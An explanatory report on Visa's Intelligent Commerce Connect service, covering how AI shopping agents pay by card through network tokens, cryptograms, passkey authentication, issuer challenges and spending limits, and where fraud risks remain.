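# Visa Intelligent Commerce Connect: how AI agents pay by card

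## Card payments, AI agents and what Visa launched

Intelligent Commerce Connect (Connect) is a service from the card network Visa that lets businesses make and accept card payments started by AI agents. An AI agent here is software built on an AI model that finds and buys things for a person or company. Visa unveiled Connect on 8 April 2026. A business links to it once through the Visa Acceptance Platform, Visa's set of payment tools for merchants and processors, and can then handle agents' purchases on Visa cards and some others. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet hand agents control of payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

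### An ordinary card payment

A card payment involves five parties. The cardholder buys from the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the issuer and the acquirer.

*Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) describes what a card network does, following a briefing by Mastercard officials to Federal Reserve staff. The network carries messages between issuers and acquirers, writes the rules and message formats, and organises the exchange of money among the banks. Mastercard does not issue cards, extend credit or sign contracts with merchants. Its officials explained that it prefers a bank to sponsor each merchant into the network because retailers have less capital than banks and no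 comparable supervision.

Online, the payment runs in roughly the order that Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work* gives to new merchants:

1. The cardholder types the card number, expiry date and security code into the merchant's checkout page.
2. A payment gateway, the service that links the checkout page to the banks, encrypts the details and passes them to the acquirer.
3. The acquirer sends a request for payment over the network to the issuer.
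4. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it holds enough money or credit. Fraud checks run at several points along the way.
5. The issuer approves or declines, and the answer travels back to the merchant.

These steps, called authorisation, take seconds and move no money. For a credit card purchase, the merchant stores the approved transaction and sends it to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day. The acquirer submits the batch to the network, which sorts the transactions by issuer and sends each issuer the details it needs to charge its customers. Bankers call this clearing. The network also adds up what each issuer owes and what each acquirer should receive, and the banks pay those totals, which is called settlement. The acquirer then credits the merchant, and the issuer debits the cardholder.

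Step 1 is the weak point. In a shop, a signature or a PIN ties the purchase to the cardholder. Online merchants can't read the card or collect a signature, so they often ask for the three-digit code on the back instead, as Herbst-Murphy notes. The code is weak evidence, since it shows only that the buyer has seen the card or a copy of its details. This has worked tolerably because a person is usually there to review the basket and place the order.

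### What changes when an agent buys

According to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for purchases by agents, existing payment systems assume that a human deals directly with a trusted page or app, and the rules on authentication, authorisation and liability all depend on that assumption.

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, for no more than $150, with good reviews. If the customer only wants suggestions, the payment process stays the same. But an agent that has to buy the shoes from an outside shop runs into problems almost immediately.

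A merchant's site may block an AI agent before it can buy anything. Merchants filter out automated visitors because bots test stolen passwords and guess card numbers on a large scale. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reported a 25% rise over six months in malicious transactions started by bots, and a 40% rise in the United States. An agent shopping for a real customer is also automated traffic, so a filter can block it by mistake, as Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* points out. Visa's *Security and Trust* says that turning away a malicious bot protects the business, while turning away an authorised agent loses a sale. The same page reports that traffic from generative AI services to US retail sites rose more than 4,700% in the year to July 2025. That figure counts visits, not purchases by agents, so it is better evidence of the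 filtering problem than of demand for agent payments.

To fill in a checkout form, an agent needs the card number, expiry date and security code. Those details also work at many other shops, so a customer who hands them over has to trust the agent, the company that runs it and any system that records what the agent types. The issuer may receive much the same message as if the cardholder had typed the number, with nothing to show that an agent made the purchase. Visa addresses these problems by giving the agent a network token, a substitute card number whose use the network can restrict.

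The harder problem is proving that the cardholder meant to buy this particular thing. AP2 breaks this into three questions: what evidence shows that the user authorized the agent to make this purchase, whether the agent's request matches what the user wanted, and who is accountable if the agent misread the instruction or invented a product feature. At an ordinary checkout, clicking the buy button settles most of this because the person clicking has seen the item and the price.

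A record of the instruction helps show whether the agent had authority to buy, but helps less in showing whether the purchase matched the instruction. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a connecting flight meeting everything the traveller specified, but with one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could dispute the charge as unauthorised, arguing that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. Nobody can write down every such condition beforehand, and even a perfect record of the request would not settle the dispute, because the disagreement is over what the request implied.

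The New York Fed's *Agentic AI and Payments* (2025) records a December 2025 advisory council meeting at which speakers from Google Cloud, Stripe and Visa compared adapting to AI agents with the earlier move from face-to-face to online sales. The comparison is fair but limited, because online shopping removed the physical card and the signature while the buyer still made the purchase.

### The announcement of 8 April 2026

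In its release, Visa (2026) presented Connect as a simple way for businesses to start dealing with agents, and listed four functions that come with the single integration:

- **Payment initiation:** starting a card payment at an agent's request.
- **Tokenization:** replacing the card number with a substitute.
- **Spend controls:** limits on what the agent may spend.
- **Authentication:** checks on who stands behind the purchase.

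The release doesn't specify the order of events in a purchase. *Visa Unveils Agentic Commerce Platform for Merchants* (Nawrocki, 2026), published on the day of the launch, describes it. When an agent starts a purchase, the system selects the right payment credential, swaps the card number for a token and routes the transaction through the relevant network. Before it passes any credentials to the merchant, it checks that the agent is acting within the limits the user set.

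Visa listed different benefits for three kinds of customer. Companies that build agents can let them pay with Visa and non-Visa cards, and can keep using their existing token vault, a secure store that holds customers' card details and issues references to them. Merchants can accept purchases that arrive under several agent protocols, the published rules by which agents and merchants exchange identity, orders or payment. They can also have their product catalogues shown to shoppers on AI platforms. For companies that process agent purchases on merchants' behalf, which Visa calls enablers, it offers to coordinate the transaction and take on compliance with PCI, the card industry's security standard for anyone who stores or handles card numbers.

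In its release, Visa described Connect as a "network, protocol, and token vault-agnostic 'on ramp'", but it was more specific about protocols than about token vaults or networks. It named four protocols, including its own Trusted Agent Protocol. It promised support for "major" token vault providers but named none. It also promised support for non-Visa cards, with the footnote "Subject to availability", but did not identify the other networks or give dates for them. A merchant reading the release in April could therefore not tell whether a given customer's Mastercard would work.

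Connect began as a pilot with Aldar, AWS, Diddo, Highnote, Mesh, Payabli and Sumvin. Visa did not say which partner was testing what. In the British version of the release, dated a day later, Visa (2026) left Aldar off the list without explanation. Aldar has the clearest documented use. TechInformed reported that Visa was working with it in the United Arab Emirates to let customers pay repetitive bills, such as property service charges, through AI agents. Nawrocki expected general availability by the end of June, and an analyst's report of 5 June still described a pilot.

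### Where Connect sits among Visa's products

Visa's names for these products resemble one another closely, and the dates help to separate them.

- **30 April 2025.** Visa launched Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of services and programming interfaces (APIs) for agents that buy with Visa cards. Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* (2025) promised tokenised cards for agents, spending limits set by the consumer, and authentication.
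- **September 2025.** Visa began a pilot of an "Intelligent Commerce" API on the Visa Acceptance Platform. On 4 September, by the date of SiliconANGLE's *Visa introduces new tools for developers building AI agents engaged in commerce* (2025), it also announced a server through which agents can reach the Visa Intelligent Commerce APIs. Visa paired the server with a toolkit for creating invoices and payment links from plain-language requests.
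- **14 October 2025.** Visa (2025) introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, by which an agent proves its identity to a merchant's website.
- **8 April 2026.** Visa unveiled Connect.

Connect is one product within Visa Intelligent Commerce, and businesses reach it through the Visa Acceptance Platform. It uses the Visa Intelligent Commerce APIs for purchases on Visa cards and the other networks' APIs for purchases on other cards. Visa's *Agentic commerce, at scale* states in its small print that Visa Intelligent Commerce is still being deployed and that the final version may lack some of the features described.

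A developer can also skip Connect and link directly to Visa Intelligent Commerce, but this route handles only Visa credentials and involves setup work that Connect's single integration is meant to reduce. According to Visa's developer documentation, the developer must join Visa's token service, its passkey service, the Trusted Agent Protocol and a registry of agents. The developer then moves from a test environment to certification and on to live payments, with Visa's approval at each stage. Connecting to the test environment alone takes about ten business days. Visa did not say in April how many of these steps remain for a business that uses Connect.

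### What is new and what is repackaged

Much of Connect existed before it had the name. The pilot API of September 2025 has documentation under two brands, Visa's own guide and Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* (2025); Cybersource is a payments company that Visa owns. Both guides predate Connect, so they are evidence of what Visa had already built or promised rather than a specification of the later product. Set against the April release, they give this picture:

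| Part of Connect | In the 2025 pilot | Announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment initiation | The agent retrieves a token and pays through the business's own payment system | Merchants can also accept purchases arriving under four agent protocols |
| Tokenization | Through Visa's Token Management Service | Other companies' token vaults as well |
| Spend controls | Each purchase request carries a description, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Listed, with no change described |
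| Authentication | The customer verifies their identity; passkeys supported | Listed, with no change described |
| Non-Visa cards | Promised, through one integration | Promised again, "subject to availability" |
| Product catalogues | Not among the listed benefits | Visa makes them readable for AI platforms |
| PCI compliance for enablers | Not among the listed benefits | Visa can take it on |

The pilot included all four headline functions and the promise of several card networks through one integration, which is the first benefit listed in the Cybersource guide. Visa had been offering support for non-Visa cards in writing for seven months when news coverage in April treated it as a feature of the launch.

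Most of the additions are for sellers. The pilot's instructions are written for a business with an AI assistant on its own website, where the customer opens an account, enrols a card, tells the assistant what to look for and picks from the results. The agent and checkout belong to the same company, or at least work together by arrangement. With protocols and catalogues, Connect is also meant to serve merchants whose customers are using another company's agent on another company's platform. Bot filters and unknown buyers cause the most trouble in that situation, which the pilot's design largely avoided.

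Outside observers have mostly described Connect as a combination of parts. TechInformed wrote that Visa was packaging several pieces of infrastructure into one product for merchants. Nawrocki quoted Don Apgar of Javelin Strategy & Research, who called it a natural extension of the Visa Acceptance Platform. McKee (2026), in *Visa establishes an early position in agentic commerce infrastructure*, described a layer that translates between protocols and coordinates payments, and noted that Visa has sold tools to merchants through Cybersource for more than 15 years. McKee's report is favourable to Visa, which licensed the reprint, but it agrees with the guides on this point.

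The analysts differ on who the customer is. Apgar said Visa's customers in card acceptance are the acquirers and processors, who would pass Connect on to their own merchants. McKee said merchants can get it either directly from Visa or from an acquirer that sells it under its own brand.

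## How a card number becomes a token an agent can use

Visa uses "token" for two things, and an agent's purchase normally involves both. They differ in who can see the real card number. One is a reference that a business stores in place of a customer's card details. The other is the network token, a substitute card number used in the payment itself.

### Vault references and network tokens

Visa's own token vault is the Token Management Service. A business stores a reference that Visa calls an instrument identifier. In the developer guide for its 2025 pilot, Visa requires only the card number to create one. The sample reply contains a 19-digit identifier, an "active" status and the partly masked card number. An instrument identifier can also represent a US or Canadian bank account.

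Storing references protects the business's own database, since a thief who copies it finds no card numbers, but it does little to protect the card number during a payment. According to Visa's *Token Management Service Developer Guide*, when a business pays with only a vault reference, Visa looks up the card number and sends it to the issuer. The real number therefore still passes through the companies in between. The vault can also return the full number to a business that has set up the right encryption keys.

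A network token keeps the real card number out of the payment. The card network generates the token, the acquirer passes it along, and only the network or the issuer converts it back to the card number. To request one, a business needs the card number and expiry date. Visa links the network token to the instrument identifier, so the business still stores a single reference, and the vault supplies the network token at payment. In India, where the central bank does not let merchants store card numbers, Visa tells them to use network tokens instead.

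Network tokens are much older than shopping agents. According to Visa, it proposed a common standard with Mastercard and American Express in October 2013. EMVCo, which oversees technical standards for card payments, developed it further. Apple Pay and Google Pay use network tokens. For agents, Visa is adding restrictions to these tokens, which banks and merchants already handle every day.

### Enrolling a card

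In the pilot, it takes five steps to make a card usable by an agent:

1. The business stores the customer's card in the vault and receives an instrument identifier.
2. The agent sends Visa a request to enrol the card. The request contains the identifier, the customer's country and phone number, an identity such as an email address, and details of the device and the app.
3. Visa tokenises the card and replies with the status PENDING. The sample reply gives the reason: the cardholder still has to authenticate.
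4. The customer verifies their identity, a check that can involve a passkey and the issuer.
5. The status changes to ACTIVE, and the agent can use the card for purchases.

The wait at PENDING matters because card details are easy to steal. Someone with a copied card number could get as far as the enrolment request, but would then have to pass the identity check. Visa also shows that the request can return ACTIVE immediately. This is probably for customers who have already passed a check, since the request has optional fields for the method, result and time of an earlier verification.

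Creating a network token and allowing an agent to use it are separate operations, although the pilot's steps combine them. For developers who link directly to Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa lists two steps: provisioning a token, which means having the network create it for a particular holder, and then enrolling it for agent purchases. The pilot's enrolment request has an optional field for the reference of an existing token, so a card could have a working token for some time before any agent can pay with it.

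The request can also record what the customer has agreed to. In the pilot guide's sample, the customer agrees to personalisation for exactly one year. This is separate from permission to pay. Visa Intelligent Commerce also includes a service that gives agents signals based on the customer's past purchases.

Before its first enrolment, the business needs to get a token requestor ID from its Visa account manager and ask Visa's support staff to enable network tokens, which they do manually.

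Visa is also piloting push provisioning, a route that starts at the bank. The customer logs in to their bank and chooses a card and the merchant that should receive it. The bank exchanges encrypted card and customer data with the token provider, then opens the merchant's app and passes the data to it. The customer signs in there or creates an account. The merchant decrypts the data and requests a network token from the vault, which obtains one and returns a reference for the merchant to store.

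Push provisioning is attractive because the customer never types a card number and has already logged in to the bank before the merchant receives anything. But only participating banks offer it, and Visa warns developers that it may contain bugs. Visa's guide for agents includes push provisioning, but it describes the steps in terms of merchants and doesn't explain how a bank would present an agent as the destination.

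### What a payment credential contains

Once the customer has chosen what to buy, the agent retrieves a payment credential, the package of data it pays with. A sample in Visa's pilot guide has these main parts:

| Part | In the sample | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | 16 digits | Takes the place of the card number |
| Expiry date | A month and year for the token | Limits the token's life separately from the card's |
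| Cryptogram | 28 characters | Shows that this use of the token is genuine |
| Requestor ID | 11 digits | Identifies who requested the token |
| Payment account reference | 29 characters | Identifies the customer's account without revealing the card number |

A merchant that sees only tokens can't recognise returning customers by card number, so the payment account reference gives it another way to connect their purchases. Visa lists "improved customer tracking" among the benefits of network tokens, though not every customer will want to be tracked.

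Much of the security comes from the cryptogram. When the business asks for a credential, the vault sends data about the token to the card network. The network generates a cryptogram, and the vault passes it to the business along with the token. Visa requires a cryptogram for any payment that the customer initiates, so an old token number copied from a merchant's records isn't enough to place a new order. For payments that the merchant initiates, such as a subscription renewal, Visa instead requires the customer to have bought from the merchant before and agreed to let it keep the card on file.

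The pilot guide's sample request for an agent's purchase specifies a cryptogram that stays valid for 10,080 minutes, or one week. Sample values in developer guides are often filler, so this may not be the usual setting. But Visa does offer extended validity for online groceries, sales involving several parties and delayed shipments, where the final charge can come well after the order. A longer validity period also gives a thief who gets hold of an unused cryptogram more time to use it.

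Visa can also restrict a token to a particular device, merchant or type of transaction. A token stolen from one shop may therefore be useless at any other, unlike a stolen card number.

In a guide for British merchants, Visa (2026) adds that tokens can be updated or disabled remotely at any time, and concludes that they are "of no use to any fraudster", which goes too far. Visa's *Security at network scale* more carefully allows for a single fraudulent use of a stolen token. If an agent's logs leaked a whole credential with its cryptogram unused, only the limits on where and how the token works could prevent fraud. Visa's terms of use also treat tokens as sensitive. Businesses must store them in line with PCI and must not keep a list that matches tokens to card numbers.

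### Tying a token to one agent

Visa promises that each token will work only for the agent that requested it, and only when that agent is buying for a particular user. The user must have an account with the agent, and Visa also ties the token to the user's device. The agent then retrieves a credential for a specific amount at a specific merchant. If the running shoes in Visa's example cost $140, a credential for $140 at the shoe shop should not pay for a $900 laptop somewhere else.

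Visa enforces this by checking the agent's request for a credential against the customer's instruction, and then checking the payment request from the merchant's side against the credential. Matching the merchant is harder than matching the amount, because the agent identifies the shop by details such as its name and web address, while the acquirer's message uses its own merchant identifier. Somebody has to establish that the two belong to the same shop. Visa says a mechanism for linking them "must be available", which sounds more like a requirement than a finished feature.

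It is also unclear how narrowly Visa defines "one agent". The link between token and agent most likely relies on the requestor ID. CardinalCommerce's *RiskRequest.ExtensionData.VisaPaymentTokenExtension (Object)*, a technical reference from an authentication company that Visa owns, defines this ID as a value for each combination of a token requestor and the domain, or setting, in which it uses tokens. The pilot's enrolment request has a field for the app's name but none for an individual agent. The link should therefore stop another company from using the token, but it may do less to separate two agents run by the same company, which matters if one malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

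Visa describes agents entering the token into a merchant's guest checkout or web form, or sending it through the merchant's API where there is one. A 16-digit token fits the card number field, but an ordinary form has no field for a 28-character cryptogram, and Visa's overview doesn't specify what the agent would enter instead. The pilot's credential request has a field for the type of security code, so Visa may supply a shorter code for forms.

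### Suspending and replacing a token

Because the token is separate from the card, it should be possible to block one agent without affecting the card or its other tokens. CardinalCommerce lists five states for a Visa token: pending, active, inactive, temporarily suspended and permanently deactivated. Temporary suspension is useful when the bank suspects a problem and wants to ask the customer first.

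The business learns of such changes through automatic notices. In March 2026 Visa added examples to its vault guide of notices sent when a token is suspended, activated or deleted, and when its expiry date or the card behind it is updated. These updates mean a new card from the bank need not interrupt an agent's regular purchases. The token and the card can also expire at different times. In one sample record in the guide, the token expires in December 2022 and the card in December 2031.

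Under Visa's terms, Visa or the relevant card network can ask a business to delete any network token, at its sole discretion. A company that builds its agent around network tokens therefore depends on the networks' continued consent for every card its customers have enrolled.

### Fraudulent tokens and the additions of June 2026

Restrictions on a token don't prevent a thief from enrolling someone else's card. A thief who passes the identity check receives a genuine token and can obtain valid cryptograms for it, which Visa calls provisioning fraud. Visa put the losses at about $450 million worldwide in 2022 and described fraudsters using social engineering, or manipulating people into giving them access. Its estimate for 2025, based on data up to July of that year, is $809 million. Some of the increase may reflect the growing number of tokens.

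Visa responded with a score for each token request, from 1 (lowest probability of fraud) to 99 (highest), which the issuer can consult before it approves the token. Visa reports that the score detected 14 times as much fraud as the scores that token requestors supply. The comparison used only the highest-risk scores, for tokens on mobile devices in January 2025, and counted fraud within seven days of provisioning. It is weak evidence of how well the score would work for agents' tokens, which could sit unused for weeks before a thief exploits them.

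On 10 June 2026, Visa (2026) announced that tokens will come with more data on the type of transaction, where the token is being used and who is making the payment. This could help the issuer recognise an agent's purchase.

The other addition is a token assurance signal. Visa evaluates how a token was issued and how its holder has used it since, then produces a signal of trust for each transaction. A token enrolled yesterday and now used to buy gift cards would presumably get a worse signal than one with a year of ordinary purchases. Visa expects issuers to use the signal to decline fewer genuine payments.

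The announcement gives no scale for the signal, no threshold and no test results. In Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 28 July, McInerney mentioned a "Token Assurance Framework" among the infrastructure Visa was building for agents. Agents will be hard to assess with any score based on behaviour, because a newly enrolled token has no history and a legitimate agent, like a thief, may buy at odd hours from shops the customer has never visited.

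### Scale and measured effects

By June 2024, ten years after launching its token technology, Visa had issued more than 10 billion tokens. In Visa's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 29 January, McInerney put the number at more than 17.5 billion, over three times the number of physical cards. By the July call, tokens accounted for nearly 60% of Visa's e-commerce transactions worldwide. The 29% share Visa reported in 2024 isn't comparable, because it covered all transactions, including those in shops.

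These numbers cover tokens in general, and neither call gave a count of tokens for agents. One card can also have separate tokens for a phone and for several merchants. The numbers do show that merchants and banks already process network tokens, so a payment from an agent using one would be familiar to them.

Visa wants to replace card numbers in e-commerce altogether. McInerney told analysts in January that guest checkout, where the buyer fills in card details by hand, had fallen from 44% of Visa's e-commerce transactions in 2019 to about 16% in fiscal 2025. Among the 25 largest sellers, it was below 4%. Visa eventually wants to eliminate guest checkout, yet it also plans to have agents pay through guest checkout forms. This looks like a stopgap for merchants that have no API for agents.

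Visa has published several estimates of what tokens do for fraud and approvals:

- In August 2022 Visa reported 28% lower fraud rates and a 3% increase in approval rates, across more than 8,600 issuers and 800,000 merchants.
- In June 2024 Visa claimed a reduction in fraud of up to 60%, and a rise in approval rates of six basis points, or 0.06 of a percentage point.
- On its security page, Visa gives a 35% reduction in e-commerce fraud rates compared with transactions without tokens.

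The fraud figures are at least consistent, since "up to 60%" is a best case and the average could still be near 30%. The approval figures are much further apart. The smaller one may spread the gain over all payments, including those that never used a token, but a merchant forecasting extra sales would get very different results from the two figures.

All of these measurements come from Visa, which sells the service. Visa's *Tokenisation at the Heart of the Digital Economy’s Transformation* cites the company's own network data, and one of its comparisons covers only merchants with an average of 1,000 online token transactions a month. Tokens are also common where fraud is probably low anyway, such as purchases by returning customers with a card on file, or payments from a phone that has just checked a fingerprint, so a simple comparison of payments with and without tokens probably overstates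 the effect of tokens. It seems likely that tokens reduce fraud, because they remove the reusable card number that thieves want, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is even less certain for agents, because none of the published figures covers their purchases separately.

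## How the cardholder approves with a passkey

Before an agent can pay, the cardholder has to prove who they are. Visa prefers that they use a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on their phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Visa has documented the steps for its 2025 pilot and for developers who link directly to Visa Intelligent Commerce, but the steps for Connect may differ.

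### How a passkey works

A password is a secret that the customer shares with a website, so a thief can steal it from the website or trick the customer into typing it on a fake page. A passkey instead uses two mathematically linked keys. The customer keeps the private key, which produces digital signatures, and shares only the public key, which the website uses to check them. The public key can't produce signatures, so a thief who copies a website's database of public keys can't use them to log in as anyone.

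Passkeys follow a standard called FIDO (Fast Identity Online). W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out how browsers handle them. The customer first registers: the device creates the pair of keys for one website and sends the site the public key. Each later approval takes four steps:

1. The website's server sends the device a challenge, a fresh string of random data.
2. The device asks the customer for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
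3. The device uses the private key to sign a reply to the challenge.
4. The server looks up the customer's public key and checks the signature.

Since every challenge is new, a thief can't reuse a recorded reply. The browser lets only the website that registered a key ask for its signature, so a fake shop with a similar address can't get one. The fingerprint only unlocks the key, and the biometric data stays on the device, according to Biometric Update's *Visa expands payment passkeys, from issuer rollout to AI agent commerce*.

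### Binding a passkey to a card and a device

Visa creates separate keys for each card number. A Visa executive explained in Biometric Update's *Visa transforming digital payments with biometric authentication* that the public key goes to Visa rather than to each shop. Visa can therefore let cardholders register once for all the places that accept its cards online.

In the pilot, the agent's company embeds a small Visa window, or iframe, in its website, and the passkey check runs inside that window. Developers on the direct route may need a popup instead. The company receives the signed result but never the private key, so its agent can't produce an approval without the customer.

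Visa ties each passkey to one combination of card and device, which it calls device binding. A customer who wants to use two cards on both a phone and a laptop would need four bindings.

Visa promises that only the device the customer enrolled will work, but many people's passkeys sync through a cloud account to their other devices, and Visa's own definition of a passkey allows this. That promise can still hold if Visa checks the device separately from the passkey. In the pilot, the business does send Visa a profile of the device, including its IP address, browser language, screen size and time zone. A new phone with a synced passkey would presumably have to go through binding again.

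### The three answers to an authentication request

Before the customer sees a prompt, the business sends Visa the device profile, the amount and the merchant's name, and asks what kind of check is available. Visa lists three possible answers in the pilot guide:

| Answer | What it means | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| AUTHENTICATE | The card already has a passkey on this device | Approves with the passkey |
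| AUTHENTICATION_REGISTRATION | There is no passkey yet, and the issuer accepts the device | Creates a passkey |
| STEP_UP_AUTHENTICATE | There is no passkey yet, and the issuer wants more proof | Passes another check, then creates a passkey |

A customer who buys running shoes on their usual phone should get the AUTHENTICATE response and only need to touch the sensor. The same customer with a new phone would get one of the other two responses, depending on the bank. Once the binding exists, Visa doesn't have to go back to the issuer for each check.

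Cybersource's newer documentation, *Payment Passkey*, renames the last answer STEP_UP_AUTHENTICATION, so developers need to check the exact wording. It describes the service as still in a pilot phase and warns of possible bugs.

On the direct route, Visa splits the process into two requests. The agent first checks whether a passkey exists. If there is none, it asks to bind the device, and the response is APPROVED, CHALLENGE or DECLINED. If the response is DECLINED, the agent has to tell the customer that binding can't go ahead, whereas the pilot's three responses include no outright refusal. Without a passkey, the agent can't register a purchase instruction, the record of what the customer wants bought, unless Visa has specifically approved that use. A refusal can therefore keep the customer from buying through the agent at all on that device.

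### When the issuer asks for more proof

If the issuer challenges the device, the customer chooses from the methods that the bank offers. Visa supports six, which fall into three groups:

- **One-time code:** the bank sends a code by text message, email or online banking. The customer enters it on the agent's site, and the business passes it on for checking.
- **Banking app:** the agent sends the customer to the bank's own app to confirm there.
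- **Phone call:** the customer calls the bank's customer service, or the bank calls the customer.

A correct code changes the response to AUTHENTICATION_REGISTRATION, and the customer can create a passkey. If the customer verifies through an app or a phone call instead, the agent can't see what happens, so it has to wait for a notice from Visa and tell the customer that it is waiting. It also has to record each attempt so that it can match the notice to the right one.

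One of the app options in the pilot guide uses 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for issuers to check online shoppers. Visa's *Cardholder Verification as part of EMV Token ID&V* recommends that issuers design separate screens for checks on a new token or device. This seems sensible because a customer who thinks they are confirming a $140 payment may not realise they are giving a new device lasting access to their card.

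These checks are probably the weakest part of the system, because a text-message code is easier to phish than a passkey. As with provisioning fraud, a thief could talk the victim into reading out the code, then register a passkey on the thief's own phone. Every later signature from that phone would be valid. Asking customers to type bank codes into an agent's website could also teach them a bad habit. Confirming in the banking app avoids that, and Visa lets banks offer passkey enrolment inside their own apps.

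### How the result travels with the payment

Once the customer approves, the business can send the signed data to Visa's token vault, along with the amount, the merchant and the billing address. The vault returns the token, a cryptogram and an e-commerce indicator. The indicator is a two-digit code that shows how well the customer has proved their identity.

Visa prints two sample replies to this request in the pilot guide. They are identical, down to the cryptogram, except for the indicator and its text label. One has 05 and "vbv", short for Verified by Visa, an older name for Visa's 3-D Secure service. The other has 07 and "internet". Cybersource's *Payer Authentication Values* gives the meanings for 3-D Secure payments, which differ between networks:

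| Indicator | On a Visa card | On a Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| 02 | Not used | Authenticated |
| 05 | Authenticated | Not used |
| 06 | Authentication attempted, with a cryptogram | Exempt from authentication, or a network token without 3-D Secure |
| 07 | Internet payment, not authenticated | Authenticated payment that the merchant initiated |

On a Visa card, 05 means that the cardholder passed a check, and 07 means that the payment came over the internet without one. The issuer may still approve a payment marked 07. Both sample replies contain an active token and a cryptogram, so a business can hold a genuine token without proof that the cardholder has just approved something. A business that takes several networks' cards has to read the indicator together with the card brand, because 07 is a bad sign on one network and a good sign on another.

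It is odd that a request with passkey data can come back as 07 at all. Visa doesn't explain the sample, but its Digital Authentication Framework, a set of rules on which payments count as authenticated, offers a possible reason. Ruggles (2022), in *Visa is introducing a Digital Authentication Framework*, listed the conditions for an 05 on token payments in the United States and Canada:

- The issuer had verified the customer when it approved the token, and the token was bound to a device.
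- The cardholder passed a check at the time of purchase.
- The merchant sent certain extra data.
- Fraud stayed at or below 0.1% of the merchant's transaction volume, and under $100,000 a month.

Under those rules, the same fingerprint scan could receive an 05 at one shop but not at another with more fraud. The pilot guide therefore promises only "eligibility" for a liability shift, which moves the loss from certain frauds away from the merchant. The details may have changed since 2022. Visa scheduled the framework's 3-D Secure programme to end in September 2026, in favour of newer methods such as its passkeys, but kept the framework's token programme.

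Visa also requires an 05 after a successful 3-D Secure challenge that involves no payment, for example when an issuer verifies a customer who is setting up a token. That 05 is evidence about the enrolment and does not show that the customer approved something the agent buys a month later.

Both sample replies come from the passkey service's general request for a token and cryptogram. The pilot has a separate request for agents, but Visa's sample reply to it contains only reference numbers and a status. It is therefore unclear which indicator an agent's purchase would normally carry.

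### What a passkey proves

According to W3C, a valid signature proves the "presence and consent" of the user who registered the key. In Visa's system, that means the cardholder approved this request on this device. The signature is much better evidence of approval than the three-digit code on the back of a card. It still depends on only the cardholder being able to unlock the device, because a relative who knows the PIN can also approve a purchase.

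What the customer consented to depends on what they saw. In W3C's example, the device shows which website made the request and which accounts are available. The agent's page shows the shoes, their size and their price. Visa receives the amount and the merchant's name with the authentication request and could later compare them with the payment, but it has no similar way to check what the page displayed. If the agent shows one pair of shoes and orders another at the same price from the same shop, the signature is still valid.

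A passkey also can't show that the agent understood the request or chose well. Suppose the customer wants shoes in a US size 10.5, the agent finds a British 10.5, and the customer approves the purchase without noticing. The passkey authentication would still work correctly, even though the shoes wouldn't fit. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*, drawing on an interview with Visa's Rubail Birwadker, reports that banks are already concerned about calls from customers whose agents misunderstood what they wanted.

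The passkey identifies the customer and not the agent, which has to prove its own identity to the merchant by other means.

### Approving each purchase or approving in advance

The strongest use of a passkey is to approve a particular item at a particular price. In Visa's example, a cardholder named Julie verifies her identity with her bank and creates a passkey when she signs up. She then asks her agent for shoes, picks a pair, and uses the passkey to approve the purchase. Juspay, a payments company that has built on Visa Intelligent Commerce, describes the same order. The customer chooses a product and a card, then completes the passkey check before the system creates the payment instruction.

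In the pilot, the customer uses the passkey earlier, verifying their identity after stating what they want and before seeing the agent's suggestions. A customer who asks for running shoes under $150 authenticates that request. They still choose the shoes and the card, but Visa lists no further identity check at that point. The passkey is therefore evidence of the request and its price limit, and any evidence of the final choice has to come from the business's records.

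A cardholder could also let the agent choose what to buy. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, Visa's Mark Nelsen described a shopper who sets a $500 limit for a hotel or an airline ticket. In his example, Visa verifies the instruction and loads it into its network, and the agent then searches and pays. Birwadker said in an interview that an agent might wait days for a price to fall, and that the biometric check at purchase applies when the customer has chosen to stay involved.

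The pilot's requests would allow this. A business must report the method, result and time of the customer's check when it registers or changes an instruction, but the agent's later request for payment credentials has no fields for a new check. Visa also marks the signed passkey data as optional at registration, so a business could report a successful check without attaching the proof, although Visa may require more in practice.

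Visa's documents therefore support both approaches, but give more detail on approval while the customer is present. Visa's *What is Agentic Commerce?* (2025), written for Europe and updated in March 2026, suggests a compromise in which the customer uses a passkey when the agent sets up a token, and again if a purchase is expensive or unusual. The agent handles everyday tasks without further approval. Visa's *Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes a progression from payments that the user actively confirms to low-risk purchases that agents make alone within tight controls.

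European law may slow that progression because its Strong Customer Authentication rules require extra proof of identity for many online payments. Biometric Update reported on a live test in Germany by Visa, the bank ING and the payment processor Worldline. The customer set conditions in advance and a merchant's agent found a product that met them, but the customer still approved the purchase with a passkey. The companies presented the test as proof that agents can work within the existing rules, but it doesn't show that an agent could have paid without the customer's approval.

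Approving every purchase gives the customer a last chance to catch a mistake, but someone who approves several grocery orders a week may soon stop reading them. Requiring approval each time also defeats the purpose of an agent meant to buy a ticket at 3 a.m. when the price drops. If the customer approves in advance, the agent can buy at any hour, but the customer never sees the final item before paying. That makes it much more important for the instruction to limit the agent precisely.

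## Spending limits and one purchase from start to finish

When a customer tells an agent to spend no more than $150, the limit at first exists only in their conversation. Visa makes the limit part of the purchase instruction that the business running the agent registers with Visa. The business must later quote the instruction's number to get payment details.

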